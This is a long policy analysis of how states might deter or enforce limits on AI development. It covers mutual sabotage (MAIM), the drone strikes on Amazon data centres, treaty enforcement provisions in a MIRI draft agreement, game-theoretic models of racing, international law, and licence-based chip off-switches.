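Nuclear weapons can reduce a state's incentive to attack a rival's AI project early. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, Fearon argues that AI is unlikely to remove a well-prepared state's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. The state could use decoys, move its forces unpredictably and disconnect its systems from networks, and the attacker could never rehearse the operation under real conditions. A state that keeps its deterrent has less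 to fear from a rival's AI, and it would suffer greater losses if it attacked a nuclear-armed rival early. If each side in the example would lose 500 from war instead of 100, attacking would be worth nothing, and even the state facing a collapse to 10% would wait.

That reasoning assumes leaders see the situation accurately. Karl Mueller of RAND, writing in the same collection, warns that the mere belief that a rival is about to gain the ability to launch a disarming first strike could provoke a preventive attack. Mazarr accepts the point but sees little sign of such beliefs so far. Most reports suggest that Chinese experts view the competition as gradual and care as much about using AI as about having the best model.

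Delaney considers whether the United States, as the leading state, could bind itself through its AI's governing rules. These would forbid the system from helping to overthrow foreign governments and require it to block attempts to build another AI without that safeguard. He doubts that the United States would accept such tight limits. China would also need to verify that the rules worked and that no unrestricted copy of the AI existed.

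The lagging state could instead close the gap by stealing model weights. Delaney suggests that China might see no need to attack if it could still steal American weights late in the race, though it might lack the chips to make full use of them. An unsigned comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article defends MAIM and says theft is arguably a form of maiming, since it also narrows the gap. This complicates a policy of deterring both theft and sabotage, because perfect security against theft would protect the leader's advantage and thereby give its rival a stronger reason for sabotage.

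The fear that a rival will lose control of its AI concerns the rival's competence more than its future incentives, because it could sincerely promise to be careful and still fail. The rival also wants to avoid disaster. Joint safety tests and agreed limits on autonomous research could reduce this fear in a way that promises about the use of power cannot.

### How much time an attack would buy

War settles the dispute for good in the example, but sabotage usually only delays a project, because the developer may have copies of the weights elsewhere and its engineers still know how to train the model. Delaney counts MAIM attacks as effective if they delay a project by at least six months. Nobody appears to have measured how long an attack would delay one.

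Let W be the months of training still to do at the original speed, m the months needed to restart, and f the share of the original computing power that the developer can assemble afterwards. The delay is then

m + W/f − W.

The table assumes that an attack destroys the whole site with four months of training left, and that restarting takes one month.

| Computing power available afterwards | Delay if a recent copy of the weights survives | Delay if three months of finished work is lost too |
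|---|---|---|
| All of it | 1 month | 4 months |
| Half | 5 months | 11 months |
| A quarter | 13 months | 25 months |

On these illustrative figures, the supply of spare chips seems to matter at least as much as the damage. If Epoch AI's count of about 20 million frontier AI chips worldwide is right, a site with 100,000 holds 0.5 per cent of them. A government that could order cloud companies to hand over their capacity might replace those chips quickly, but a country with few spare chips could not.

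Analysts disagree about whether sabotage would work. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argued, in Mazarr's summary, that without nuclear weapons neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland. Wildeford and Delaney add that developers could rebuild, move their training, spread it over many sites or put it underground. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that today's projects depend on huge, hot buildings that are hard to hide, that most laboratories have lax security, and that a powerful state could block the supply of advanced hardware for months or years. Protecting a project against these threats would slow it down.

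Both sides may be right about different goals. Stopping one training run could require damaging only a few sites. Keeping a large AI power from resuming would require a much larger attack that also hit its spare capacity. Blocking the chip supply would have the longest effect, but the enforcer buys its advanced chips from the same few factories.

The value of a delay also depends on what happens during it. Wildeford and Delaney estimate that China was about six months behind the United States in the period up to 2025. A six-month setback to US projects could erase a lead of that size, unless the United States responded with sabotage that delayed Chinese projects by just as much. A state that relies on delay may also have to attack again. If each attack carried a 5% risk of major war and delayed the rival by six months, holding it back for five years would take ten attacks and carry a cumulative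 risk of about 40%.

### The attacks on Amazon's data centres

The war between Iran and the United States gives some evidence about what happens when a military attacks data centres. On 1 March 2026, after American and Israeli strikes on Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone damaged a third in Bahrain by landing nearby. Amazon confirmed that the strikes caused structural damage and cut power, and that water used on the fires caused further damage, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry's vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the Uptime Institute, which studies data-centre reliability, considered this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of Amazon's size.

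On 21 July Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had struck Amazon's Bahrain site again, this time with cruise missiles, and completely destroyed it. Daily Pakistan's *Amazon Web Services' Cloud Infrastructure in Bahrain comes under Iranian Strikes* (2026) noted that the Bahraini authorities had not yet responded, and TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) treated the destruction as an Iranian claim. Neither Amazon nor Bahrain seems to have confirmed the missile attack, so it is much less certain than the drone strikes in March.

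Iran did not say in either case that it was trying to stop an AI project. It said it had targeted the Bahrain site in March because Amazon hosted American military work there. Amazon declined to discuss this. Iran meant the July attack as retaliation for an American strike on a nuclear power plant under construction.

Two days after the March strikes, Amazon reported progress with repairs in the Emirates. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reported that the company's data centres in both countries were still offline in mid-September, more than six months after the strikes. Continuing danger in the region may explain part of the long outage.

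The effect on users was smaller. Banks, payment companies and a ride-hailing service in the Gulf suffered outages, but Amazon told customers to move their work to other regions, and AP described the disruption as local and limited. An AI developer with enough chips elsewhere could also move its work, so an attack may close a site for much longer than it interrupts the project there. The attacks provide little evidence about whether sabotage in peacetime would stay limited, because the two sides were already at war and the buildings were in third countries.

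### Whether the conflict would stay limited

A state that threatens sabotage has to expect threats in return. Wildeford and Delaney point to the 2018 American nuclear posture review, under which the United States might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might choose to risk American dominance rather than nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja use the same kind of American warning as evidence that vague red lines deter. But if such warnings deter attacks on the power grid, they may also deter serious attacks on American AI projects, and MAIM depends on China's willingness to carry out those attacks.

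Minor sabotage would probably stay below that threshold, but it would also tend to delay the rival least. More severe attacks also carry a risk of honest mistakes. Delaney notes that China seemingly has no long-range missile that the United States would know to be non-nuclear. American commanders who saw a Chinese missile approaching a remote data centre would have to decide whether it carried a nuclear warhead before it landed.

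Defenders of MAIM rely on gradual escalation. By starting with mild sabotage, China could show that it was serious and leave time to negotiate. This would also help address another of Delaney's worries, that American officials might dismiss China's threats after many earlier "final warnings" led to nothing.

Sabotage works as a warning only if the target recognises it as one. Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM does not need attribution, but they also want early sabotage to communicate rising discomfort. The target would not learn of the saboteur's discomfort if it blamed a failed training run on faulty equipment, as Iran did for a time with its centrifuges, or on the wrong country. The saboteur could privately admit what it had done, but it would then lose deniability and face a greater risk of retaliation.

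Even a rival that understood the message might not give way. Delaney thinks the American public would much prefer a settlement to a nuclear war, but that hawks could still prevail by presenting restraint as weakness. He thinks restraint would be easier if Washington could say it was slowing down because of its own safety worries, or if Beijing accepted the same limits. He would expect escalation if China sabotaged American projects and raced ahead with its own.

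### Whether the threat would change a rival's plans

Hendrycks and Khoja quote a fundamental objection by Rehman and colleagues to MAIM as a deterrent. A state loses its AI project whether it gives the project up or suffers a successful attack, so it may as well go ahead. This is the earlier result that interruption alone cannot deter a violator with nothing else to lose.

Proponents reply that MAIM can be useful even when it does not stop a rival altogether. Because the threat applies to especially risky methods, above all fully autonomous AI research, it encourages the rival to choose safer ones. A rival that continues with the risky methods must spend heavily on protection, which slows it down, and its refusal to talk or open its sites confirms that others are right to be alarmed.

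A numerical example shows when mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) would push a state towards safer methods. Suppose autonomous research is worth 100 to the state if it succeeds, and a slower path that rivals tolerate is worth 40. If sabotage would leave the state with nothing, the threat deters it from autonomous research once the chance of successful sabotage exceeds 60%, even with no further penalty. But if the state could return to the slower path afterwards, and the lost time reduced that path's value only to 30, the chance would have to exceed about 86%. MAIM can therefore deter only if an attack is likely to work and the setback is large. The state must also expect rivals to leave the slower path alone, because it gains less by choosing that path if they might sabotage it too.

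Delaney has estimated the odds of the whole sequence, with the United States as the leader and China as the enforcer. He puts the chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless at about 70%. If it does, he sees a 60% chance of attacks that delay American AI development by at least six months, and if those happen, a 60% chance that the United States backs down. The combined probability is about 25%. These figures are one researcher's judgements, and they may leave out the best outcome, in which deterrence succeeds, the United States holds back and China never attacks, because the second step requires attacks that cause a delay. Delaney recognises the possibility of successful deterrence elsewhere in the review but does not give it a separate probability.

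### The case for resilience in 2026

Several of MAIM's critics would make AI projects harder to attack instead of keeping them vulnerable. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), a RAND paper published in April, proposes that the United States strengthen its AI industry against attack and develop defences against the military uses of a rival's AI. The strategy aims to get through the transition to AGI without a disaster, whoever leads, and would not restrict the pace of AI development. The name "rideout" fits the Cold War idea behind it, that a state able to absorb a first strike has less reason to launch one in a panic.

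Mazarr's version, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, adds a formal promise by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI development. He admits that the two governments trust each other too little for the promise to be enough. He would therefore support it with better intelligence, continued investment so that neither country falls far behind, and preparation across society for accidents and misuse. In terms of the model of shifting power, he wants to keep the balance from shifting fast enough to make an attack attractive.

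Hendrycks and Khoja's best answer is that protected projects may frighten rivals more. A state that can watch a foreign AI programme and knows it could disrupt it has some reason to wait, but it loses that reassurance if the programme is hidden in guarded, dispersed sites. They suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might start a preventive war if it lost hope of either disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. Resilience is therefore safest when the gap between rivals is small or closes quickly. It does little for a state that is far behind and expects to stay there.

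One of the nine recommendations in an August report from CNAS is that American officials hold an exercise on stopping a Chinese bid for artificial general intelligence, to work out when and how Washington might intervene. The report's executive summary does not mention military strikes, but the Chinese state newspaper Global Times said the report openly discussed them, including a pre-emptive strike on Chinese data centres. The newspaper called talk of attacking civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". It also said the lead author, Jacob Stokes, had conceded that such options could cause severe tension and raise the danger of military escalation.

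Such an exercise does not commit anyone to an attack, and it might persuade officials that one would fail. But Global Times stressed that CNAS is close to the US government and warned that its ideas could become policy. The newspaper said China would not let "this fantasy" succeed, but did not say how China would respond. A Chinese planner who shared the newspaper's view would have good reason to disperse and hide the country's chips. That would make a limited attack less likely to work and any future agreement on training runs harder to verify.

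## Penalties written into an international agreement

An international agreement could give an enforcer what a unilateral threat lacks, namely a limit that the violator's own government has accepted and a settled procedure for dealing with breaches. But someone still has to act on a breach. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, made this point in a 1961 article called "After Detection—What?". Governments were then arguing about how to catch a country that secretly tested nuclear weapons. Iklé replied that the risk of detection would not deter a country that expected to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction", a line that Roberts (2001) quotes in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*

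### What follows detection

In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), a RAND memorandum, Iklé considered the possible reactions to a violation: world opinion, the injured country's political response, military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, and measures that go further. He expected little from world opinion, because people forget. According to Roberts, he also thought sanctions would be hard to sustain, since the injured country might not want to endanger its other policies over a violation that had already happened.

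Restoring the earlier situation is a weak deterrent. If one country resumes testing and the other follows, the violator is no worse off than it would have been without an agreement, and it gets ahead if nobody notices. This matches the earlier result that interrupting a training run can't deter a violator with nothing else to lose. Iklé therefore wanted measures that would leave the violator worse off in the long run, such as a lasting increase in the injured country's military spending. He called this a "double sacrifice" because the enforcer would have to pay for the weapons and accept a more dangerous arms race.

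In 1946, Bernard Baruch, a financier representing the US government, proposed to the United Nations that an international authority control all dangerous atomic work. Countries would agree in advance that violators would face swift and certain punishment, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect them. The Soviet Union, which had no bomb and expected to lose most votes at the UN, insisted on its veto and wanted the Americans to give up their bombs first. The plan failed. Dean Acheson, who had overseen the American report on which Baruch drew, thought that the punishment clause added nothing to a treaty and would almost certainly make the Soviet Union refuse. Without a veto, the other countries could have voted to punish the Soviet Union, but they might still have had to fight a war to do it.

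The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, has a weaker procedure. Its inspectors report a suspected breach to the director general, who passes it to a board of member states. If the board finds that a country has broken its commitments, it can cut off the agency's technical help and must report the case to the Security Council. The agency can't impose sanctions, and any permanent member of the Council can veto them. In February 2003 the board reported North Korea, which had expelled inspectors and announced it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most countries have renounced nuclear weapons. The Council adopted no resolution in response that year, and North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006.

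Enforcement also depends on who feels threatened. Roberts observes that Middle Eastern members of the NPT showed little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian members showed little interest in Iraq's. An agreement on AI might avoid this problem if governments believed that superintelligence built anywhere would endanger them all. If they saw a violation only as China gaining on the United States, or the reverse, many would probably leave the dispute to those two countries.

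### How the MIRI draft handles a violation

MIRI's draft treaty has the most detailed enforcement articles of any AI proposal covered here. Its governing body, the Executive Council, would at first consist only of the United States and China. A technical body under the council would run the monitoring.

Under Article X, countries would rely mainly on their own intelligence services to find violations, and the technical body would pass everything it learned, unfiltered, to the US and Chinese governments. Each would then reach its own conclusions, which matters because neither is likely to accept the other's word. Roberts notes that even American allies came to doubt US evidence of violations after the Reagan administration failed to persuade them that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons. The draft also protects whistleblowers and requires member states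 to offer them asylum.

Any member could ask for a challenge inspection of a suspicious site. If the council agreed, the host country would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. But the draft allows only 20 such inspections a year on one country's territory. At that rate, checking the 585 sites that an enforcer's instruments flagged in the earlier example would take about 29 years if they were all in one country.

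Under Article XI, a member that suspects another of a violation must first ask for an explanation, which is due within five days. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the member can take the case to the council. The council can order closer monitoring, require the violator to surrender chips, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions, which include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes.

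The council takes all "proactive" decisions by consensus, and these appear to include findings that someone has broken the agreement. The United States and China could therefore each protect themselves at several points by withholding consent.

| Step | Who decides | Could the United States or China block it in its own case? |
|---|---|---|
| Raising a concern | Any member | No |
| Approving a declared run above 10²² FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors, who must both agree | No, either side can refuse |
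| Pausing a monitored run | The technical body | Yes, by veto |
| Challenge inspection | The council | Yes |
| Finding a violation and calling for sanctions | The council | Apparently yes |
| Protective Action | Any member that has credible evidence | No |
| Reviewing a Protective Action afterwards | The council | Apparently yes |

Baruch wanted a council whose members could not veto punishment. Scher and colleagues keep the veto, but Article XII of their agreement allows each member to act without the council's permission. The member must have credible evidence that someone is trying to develop superintelligence in breach of the rules. Its response must be necessary and proportionate, and except in emergencies it should try sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council first. It must also state publicly what it is attacking, why, and what would make it stop. The other members promise not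 to retaliate against a "measured" action.

The country under attack may well deny that it broke the agreement or that the attack was restrained, so it seems unlikely to keep that promise. Article XII also weakens assurance because it lets the attacker judge the evidence for itself. The council's review is supposed to discourage abuse, but if a finding needs consensus, the United States or China could block criticism of its own attack, which a smaller country could not do. The article permits action without requiring it, so a violator could still hope that nobody would be willing to act.

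The timetable is fast by diplomatic standards. An explanation and an inspection could take as little as six days, plus the council's deliberations. A site with 1,000 H100 chips would need nearly 12 days to reach the draft's strict cap, but one with 10,000 would need little more than a day. Because the cap is deliberately low, a response that came after the larger site had passed it might still stop the site in time.

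The draft leaves the punishment of individuals to their own governments. Under Article IX, each country would create or empower an agency to penalise researchers who do forbidden work. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might also consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

### Countries that stay outside or leave

Members could not normally sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members. The Chemical Weapons Convention puts similar pressure on countries to join by prohibiting sales of certain useful chemicals to those that don't. Non-members could still rent computing power in members' monitored data centres, though the drafters say members could cut off this access too.

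In 2025 Haydn Belfield, an AI governance researcher, proposed using access to chips as the main incentive for countries to meet a common standard for regulating frontier AI. An International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would check whether each country's rules met the standard. A Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the NPT, would stop countries without certified rules from importing advanced chips. Exporters would only have to refuse sales to enforce it, which is a much more credible threat than an attack. The penalty would be weak against a country that makes its own chips or has already stockpiled them.

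Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued in a 2023 article for TIME that this would not be enough. If a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster of AI chips, he wrote, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He thought they should fear a breach of the moratorium more than an armed conflict. Katzke and Futerman (2024) quote the airstrike passage in *The Manhattan Trap* as an example of the view that a treaty needs very strong enforcement. Like Yudkowsky's proposal, the MIRI draft could lead to an attack on a country for breaking rules it never accepted, since Protective Actions can target outsiders as well as members, but the draft adds the conditions in Article XII.

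A member could leave the draft agreement after giving 12 months' notice. During that year it would have to hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable, and it would remain open to attack if it later tried to build superintelligence. These terms are meant to keep members from doing what North Korea did when it joined the NPT, left it and then tested a bomb. But a country leaving because it wants superintelligence has little reason to give up its chips, so the other members might have to decide whether to attack as soon as it gave notice.

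Scher and colleagues also sketch how governments might introduce the agreement gradually. The American and Chinese leaders would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The governments would then set up secure channels between officials, exchange confidential information about data centres and announce large training runs in advance. They would bring the full agreement, including its penalties, into force only after negotiating limits and testing the monitoring.

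Leaving the penalties until late would let both sides learn how often their monitoring gives false alarms before anyone could use an alarm to justify an attack. But a government that hid a training run in the early years would break only a political promise, and chips would meanwhile spread and become harder to find.

### How much punishment the race requires

Two simple models from game theory describe the race. In each, two states choose whether to restrain their AI development or to race. Each cell lists state A's payoff first and state B's second.

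In a prisoner's dilemma, each state gains by cheating:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| A races | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B shows restraint, A gets 12 by racing and 10 by showing restraint. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by showing restraint. A therefore races whatever it expects B to do, and B reasons the same way. Both end up with 1, although each would have had 10 if both had shown restraint.

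In a trust dilemma, each state prefers restraint as long as the other restrains too. The payoffs below are those that Katzke and Futerman use:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Racing alone is now worth only 2, so a state that trusts its rival has no reason to cheat. Let s be A's estimate of the chance that B restrains. A expects 10s from restraint and 2s + (1 − s) from racing, so it restrains when s is more than one ninth, or about 11%. On these figures, even very imperfect monitoring would give A enough confidence to restrain.

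In the prisoner's dilemma, a state gains 2 more by racing alone than by restraining itself, so the expected penalty must exceed 2 to deter it. If the chance of punishment is 30%, as in the starting case of the earlier model, the actual penalty must exceed 6.7. An expected penalty of 10 for racing alone would lower the payoff from 12 to 2 and turn the first table into the second. But each side would still need some confidence that the other was restraining itself, so penalties can't entirely replace monitoring.

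### Whether restraint is the rational choice

Katzke and Futerman argue that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. They start from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race, namely that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. On those assumptions, rivals would have reason to attack an American project before it was finished. Such an advantage would also require AI to improve extremely quickly, which would leave little time to learn how to control it. Even if the project succeeded, the few people in charge of the system could dominate their own country and end the democracy that the project was supposed to protect.

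If racing is that dangerous, no informed government would want to do it alone, so Katzke and Futerman conclude that a treaty would need little enforcement. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (November 2026), the law professors Martin and Kelly similarly argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. In the prisoner's dilemma above, restraint is rational only if there is a penalty or some expectation of future dealings, so their conclusion depends on how governments judge the payoffs.

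A government that is confident of controlling the technology might judge them differently. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States is 90% sure it could control superintelligence and sees a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. The United States cares only about survival, and regards Chinese dominance as just as bad as losing control. It builds the system, because building carries a 10% risk and holding back carries a 20% risk. To hold back, it would need to be more than 90% sure that China would restrain itself, compared with 11% in the trust dilemma above, because the trust required rises with a government's confidence that it can control the technology.

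In that example, winning has no value. Suppose instead that a government values sole, safe control of superintelligence at 15, mutual restraint at 10 and disaster at 0, and that its rival is certain to show restraint. The table shows how the government's choice depends on how confident it is that it could succeed safely. The last column assumes that a violator has a 30% chance of being punished and keeps its gain.

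| Confidence of safe success | Payoff from racing alone | Gain over restraint | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.5 | None | None |
| 80% | 12 | 2 | 6.7 |
| 90% | 13.5 | 3.5 | 11.7 |
| 99% | 14.9 | 4.9 | 16.2 |

On these illustrative figures, a government is in a trust dilemma when its confidence is below two thirds, and in a prisoner's dilemma above that. Two governments facing the same technology could therefore be in different dilemmas. If Washington were 90% confident and Beijing 50%, only Washington would need to face a threat to stay in the agreement.

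Katzke and Futerman reasonably reply that controlling the system is only one of the things that has to go right. A government might estimate a 90% chance of controlling the system, an 80% chance of avoiding a war and a 90% chance of preserving its political institutions. Its overall chance of success would then be about 65%, just low enough to make restraint the better choice. But a leader who expected to be in charge might not count the concentration of power as a danger. That leader would leave out the third condition and put the chance of success at 72%, which is high enough to make racing the better choice.

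The risk of war in this calculation is also a penalty. Katzke and Futerman think that fear of conflict "may be enforcement enough", and they cite a war game in which states that were falling behind regularly turned to military action. If a government doubted that its rival would attack, racing would look safer and the treaty would again need a formal penalty. Their argument therefore depends on a believable threat of force, even though the treaty would not have to contain one.

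Their case is most convincing to governments that already see superintelligence as decisive and hard to control. A government that expects gradual progress, as many Chinese experts reportedly do, may see little danger in continuing and little reason to sign. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

### What an agreement changes in law

The UN Charter forbids states to use or threaten force against each other. The main exceptions are self-defence and action authorised by the Security Council. A government that publicly promises to bomb any data centre hosting a forbidden training run may therefore break the law by making the threat, even if it never attacks.

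Scher and colleagues base Protective Actions on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence. They add that the speed and scale of the danger may require states to act before superintelligence exists. This reading is doubtful because Article 51 refers to a case where "an armed attack occurs", and lawyers who extend it to future attacks usually require the attack to be imminent. A training run is not an armed attack, and the model's owner may never use it as a weapon. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and claimed self-defence, the Security Council unanimously condemned the raid.

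Members of the agreement could argue that they had all consented to Protective Actions by signing it. States sometimes invite foreign forces onto their territory, but they can withdraw the invitation, and a government about to lose a data centre would surely do so. The UN Charter also overrides other treaties that conflict with it. The argument fails altogether for a country that never joined, because a treaty can't bind a state without its consent.

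An agreement makes more difference to peaceful penalties than to forcible ones. States may always take unfriendly steps that break no obligation, such as refusing visas. If another state has broken a duty owed to them, they may also take countermeasures, which means suspending some of their own obligations until it complies. Countermeasures must be proportionate and must not involve force.

| Response | If training breaks no agreement | Against a member that broke the agreement |
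|---|---|---|
| Refusing visas or ending chip sales | Lawful unless another treaty forbids it | Lawful |
| Suspending trade commitments to the violator | Usually unlawful | Lawful if proportionate |
| Mild cyber sabotage | Probably unlawful | Possibly lawful as a countermeasure |
| Bombing a data centre | Unlawful without a valid claim of self-defence or Council authorisation | The same, apart from the disputed argument about consent |

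Under the usual rules for treaties of this kind, every member could respond to a serious breach, because one state's cheating changes the position of all the others. A state enforcing the treaty could therefore assemble a coalition for sanctions more easily than if it had only declared its own red line. The treaty would give it much less legal support for an attack.

The UN Security Council has broader powers than any group of treaty members. Even without an AI agreement, it could decide that a training run threatened international peace, then order sanctions that bind every UN member or authorise force. But these measures need nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. The UN Charter requires a country to abstain from voting on its own dispute only in votes on settling it peacefully, so the United States and China can each veto enforcement against themselves.

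### Punishing a state that can hit back

Iklé's question is hardest to answer for these two countries. They are the most likely to be able to build superintelligence, and each could retaliate in kind against sanctions or an attack. Describing the penalties in detail in an agreement doesn't reduce the risk of imposing them on a nuclear power.

The United States and the Soviet Union faced the same difficulty. Their 1972 agreements on strategic arms set up a joint commission where officials could discuss suspected violations, rather than a court with authority over both countries. If discussion failed, the injured side could stop complying too. The equivalent for AI would be a threat to resume frontier training. This threat needs no vote, and it is believable under both payoff tables because a state whose rival races gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back.

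Suppose the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma table are yearly and the agreement is meant to last ten years. A state that cheats in secret gains 2 a year over restraint. Once the other side finds out and resumes training, the cheating state loses 9 a year compared with restraint. Cheating would leave the state better off only if it could hide the cheating for more than eight years. But this calculation assumes that neither side wins in the meantime. If the cheating state could finish a superintelligence in two years and use it to disable its rival's projects, it would avoid the later losses.

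Resuming training is also a strange penalty for governments that signed because they thought superintelligence might kill everyone, since they would be punishing a dangerous act by doing it themselves. Scher and colleagues recognise that leaders might have to weigh the risk that a covert project succeeds against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. The more a government fears the technology, the less believable its threat to resume, and the more reason it has to consider sabotage or an attack.

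The drafters mention two ways to penalise a great power without a vote or a military strike. The United States and China could install kill switches in each other's chip clusters, or keep important clusters in third countries that could confiscate them if either side withdrew. The drafters left both ideas out because they wanted to keep the agreement's deterrents to a minimum. Either arrangement would make punishment easier to carry out and therefore more credible. However, a kill switch would also let each country disable the other's chips even if the other had complied, so each would have to trust the other not to use it first.

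## Making a threat believable before any violation

A treaty can specify an exact penalty and still not convince anyone that the enforcer will impose it. A rival may expect the enforcer to weigh the downsides of acting after a violation and find a reason to do nothing. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, quotes Schelling's advice to leave "as little room as possible for judgment or discretion" at that point. An enforcer can do this in several ways, all of which have drawbacks for the enforcer.

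### Paying in advance or pledging in public

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, compared two ways for a leader to show that a threat is serious. Leaders can sink costs by spending on something beforehand, such as mobilising troops, or tie their own hands by setting up a loss they will suffer only if they fail to act. Fearon's example of such a loss was the audience cost, the support a leader loses at home by backing down from a public threat. In a 1994 article, he had argued that this cost grows as a confrontation goes on, and that democracies' threats may be more believable because voters can remove a leader who retreats.

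Suppose stopping a forbidden training run is worth 100 to a determined government and 40 to a lukewarm one. The penalty would stop the run, but either government would lose 60 by imposing it. The rival doesn't know which kind of government it faces.

| Enforcer's result after a violation | Determined government | Lukewarm government |
|---|---|---|
| Imposes the penalty | +40 | −20 |
| Does nothing, having made no pledge | 0 | 0 |
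| Does nothing, having made a pledge that costs 25 to break | −25 | −25 |

Without a pledge, the lukewarm government would do nothing, so the rival has reason to doubt both governments. The determined government could prove itself by spending slightly more than 40 in advance, because a lukewarm one would not spend that much even for a threat that was sure to work. It would never get that money back, whereas with a public pledge it loses nothing if the rival gives way. The rival should believe the pledge because either government would keep it. But if the rival goes ahead anyway, the lukewarm government is caught in the commitment trap, where it imposes a penalty that leaves it 20 worse off because breaking the pledge would leave it 25 worse off.

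Similarly, leaders in Fearon's model did better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, although tying their hands created a greater risk of war. They also never bluffed, because rivals ignored any signal that a bluffer would also be willing to send. Fearon acknowledged that real crises don't always follow this logic.

To back a training limit, an enforcer could sink costs by paying for a permanent corps of inspectors or by stockpiling minerals that the rival might withhold in retaliation. The stockpile would show resolve and also make sanctions cheaper to impose later. To deter theft, the enforcer could fund investigators and prepare sanctions files on the most likely buyers of stolen weights. But it would have to hide some preparations, such as a way into the rival's computers.

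A public pledge might set a limit on the size of training runs and name the sanctions for exceeding it, or promise to blacklist, within 60 days, any company caught running stolen weights. Such a pledge works better against training than against theft, because voters have to know about a violation to punish a leader for ignoring it. A company that finishes a forbidden model will probably announce or sell it. But if only secret evidence shows who has the stolen weights, a leader can drop the matter without voters noticing. Experiments have also tested whether voters punish leaders who back down.

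### Delegating the decision or leaving it to chance

A government could make a threatened penalty more believable by giving up control over whether to impose it. *Dr. Strangelove*, the 1964 film on which Schelling advised Stanley Kubrick, shows an extreme version, a "doomsday machine" that retaliates automatically and that nobody can switch off. Less drastic versions are possible. For training, the government could require an independent commission to order sanctions whenever inspectors certify that a run has passed the limit. For theft, it could let the owner of stolen weights sue anyone who uses them and seize the user's assets, so that the victim decides whether to act.

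A delegate who has no trade talks to protect is more likely to carry out the penalty. But the government can no longer drop the penalty in exchange for concessions, and it must accept the delegate's mistakes. The rival may also suspect that a legislature that delegated the decision could take it back in a crisis.

Brinkmanship, Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance", suits penalties too terrible to impose deliberately. The enforcer threatens to do something that might start a war, rather than to start one outright. If sabotaging a data centre carried a 3% risk of a war in which each side would lose 5,000, the expected loss would be 150 for each. That would deter a violator that stood to gain 100, provided it was sure the sabotage would follow. Because the enforcer would face the same risk, its threat is believable if stopping the run is worth more than 150 to it.

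A threat to keep raising the risk until the violator complies could apply to a training run, because the violator can end the danger by stopping the run. It fits stolen weights poorly, because the thief has already finished and the enforcer has no clear point at which to stop raising the risk.

Reiter doubts that governments really bind themselves in any of these ways. He argues that states avoided doing so during and after the Cold War because being dragged into the wrong war would have been so harmful. His evidence concerns war, and a mistaken sanction does much less harm. Yet the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act fits his argument, because the president can waive its compulsory sanctions. A government unsure what is happening inside a rival's data centre has even more reason to keep the option of not acting.

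### Chips that need permission to keep working

A penalty is easier to believe if the enforcer can impose it by doing nothing. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes AI chip licences that act as temporary passwords. Each unlocks a set amount of work, after which the chip stops or slows down until its owner obtains another licence. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) gives a detailed design that spreads thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each chip.

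1. When the chip is switched on, every block has an allowance of zero and refuses to work.
2. Each block generates a long random number, and the chip's owner sends these numbers to the licensing authority.
3. If the authority approves, it signs a licence for each number with a secret key.
4. The block checks the signature against a matching public key in its own circuits and, if it is valid, increases its allowance.
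5. Every operation uses up some of the allowance, and at zero the block stops again.

The owner can't reuse an old licence, because the number is new each time. Taking the chip apart wouldn't help anyone forge a licence, because the chip contains only the public key. Each block performs a small task that the chip needs, such as part of an addition, so an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without breaking the chip. Even 10,000 blocks would take up only about 0.5% of an H100.

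Petrie chose expiring licences over an "off" signal because no signal can reliably reach a chip that its owner has shielded and disconnected. The authority can disable a smuggled chip without finding it, by not renewing its licence.

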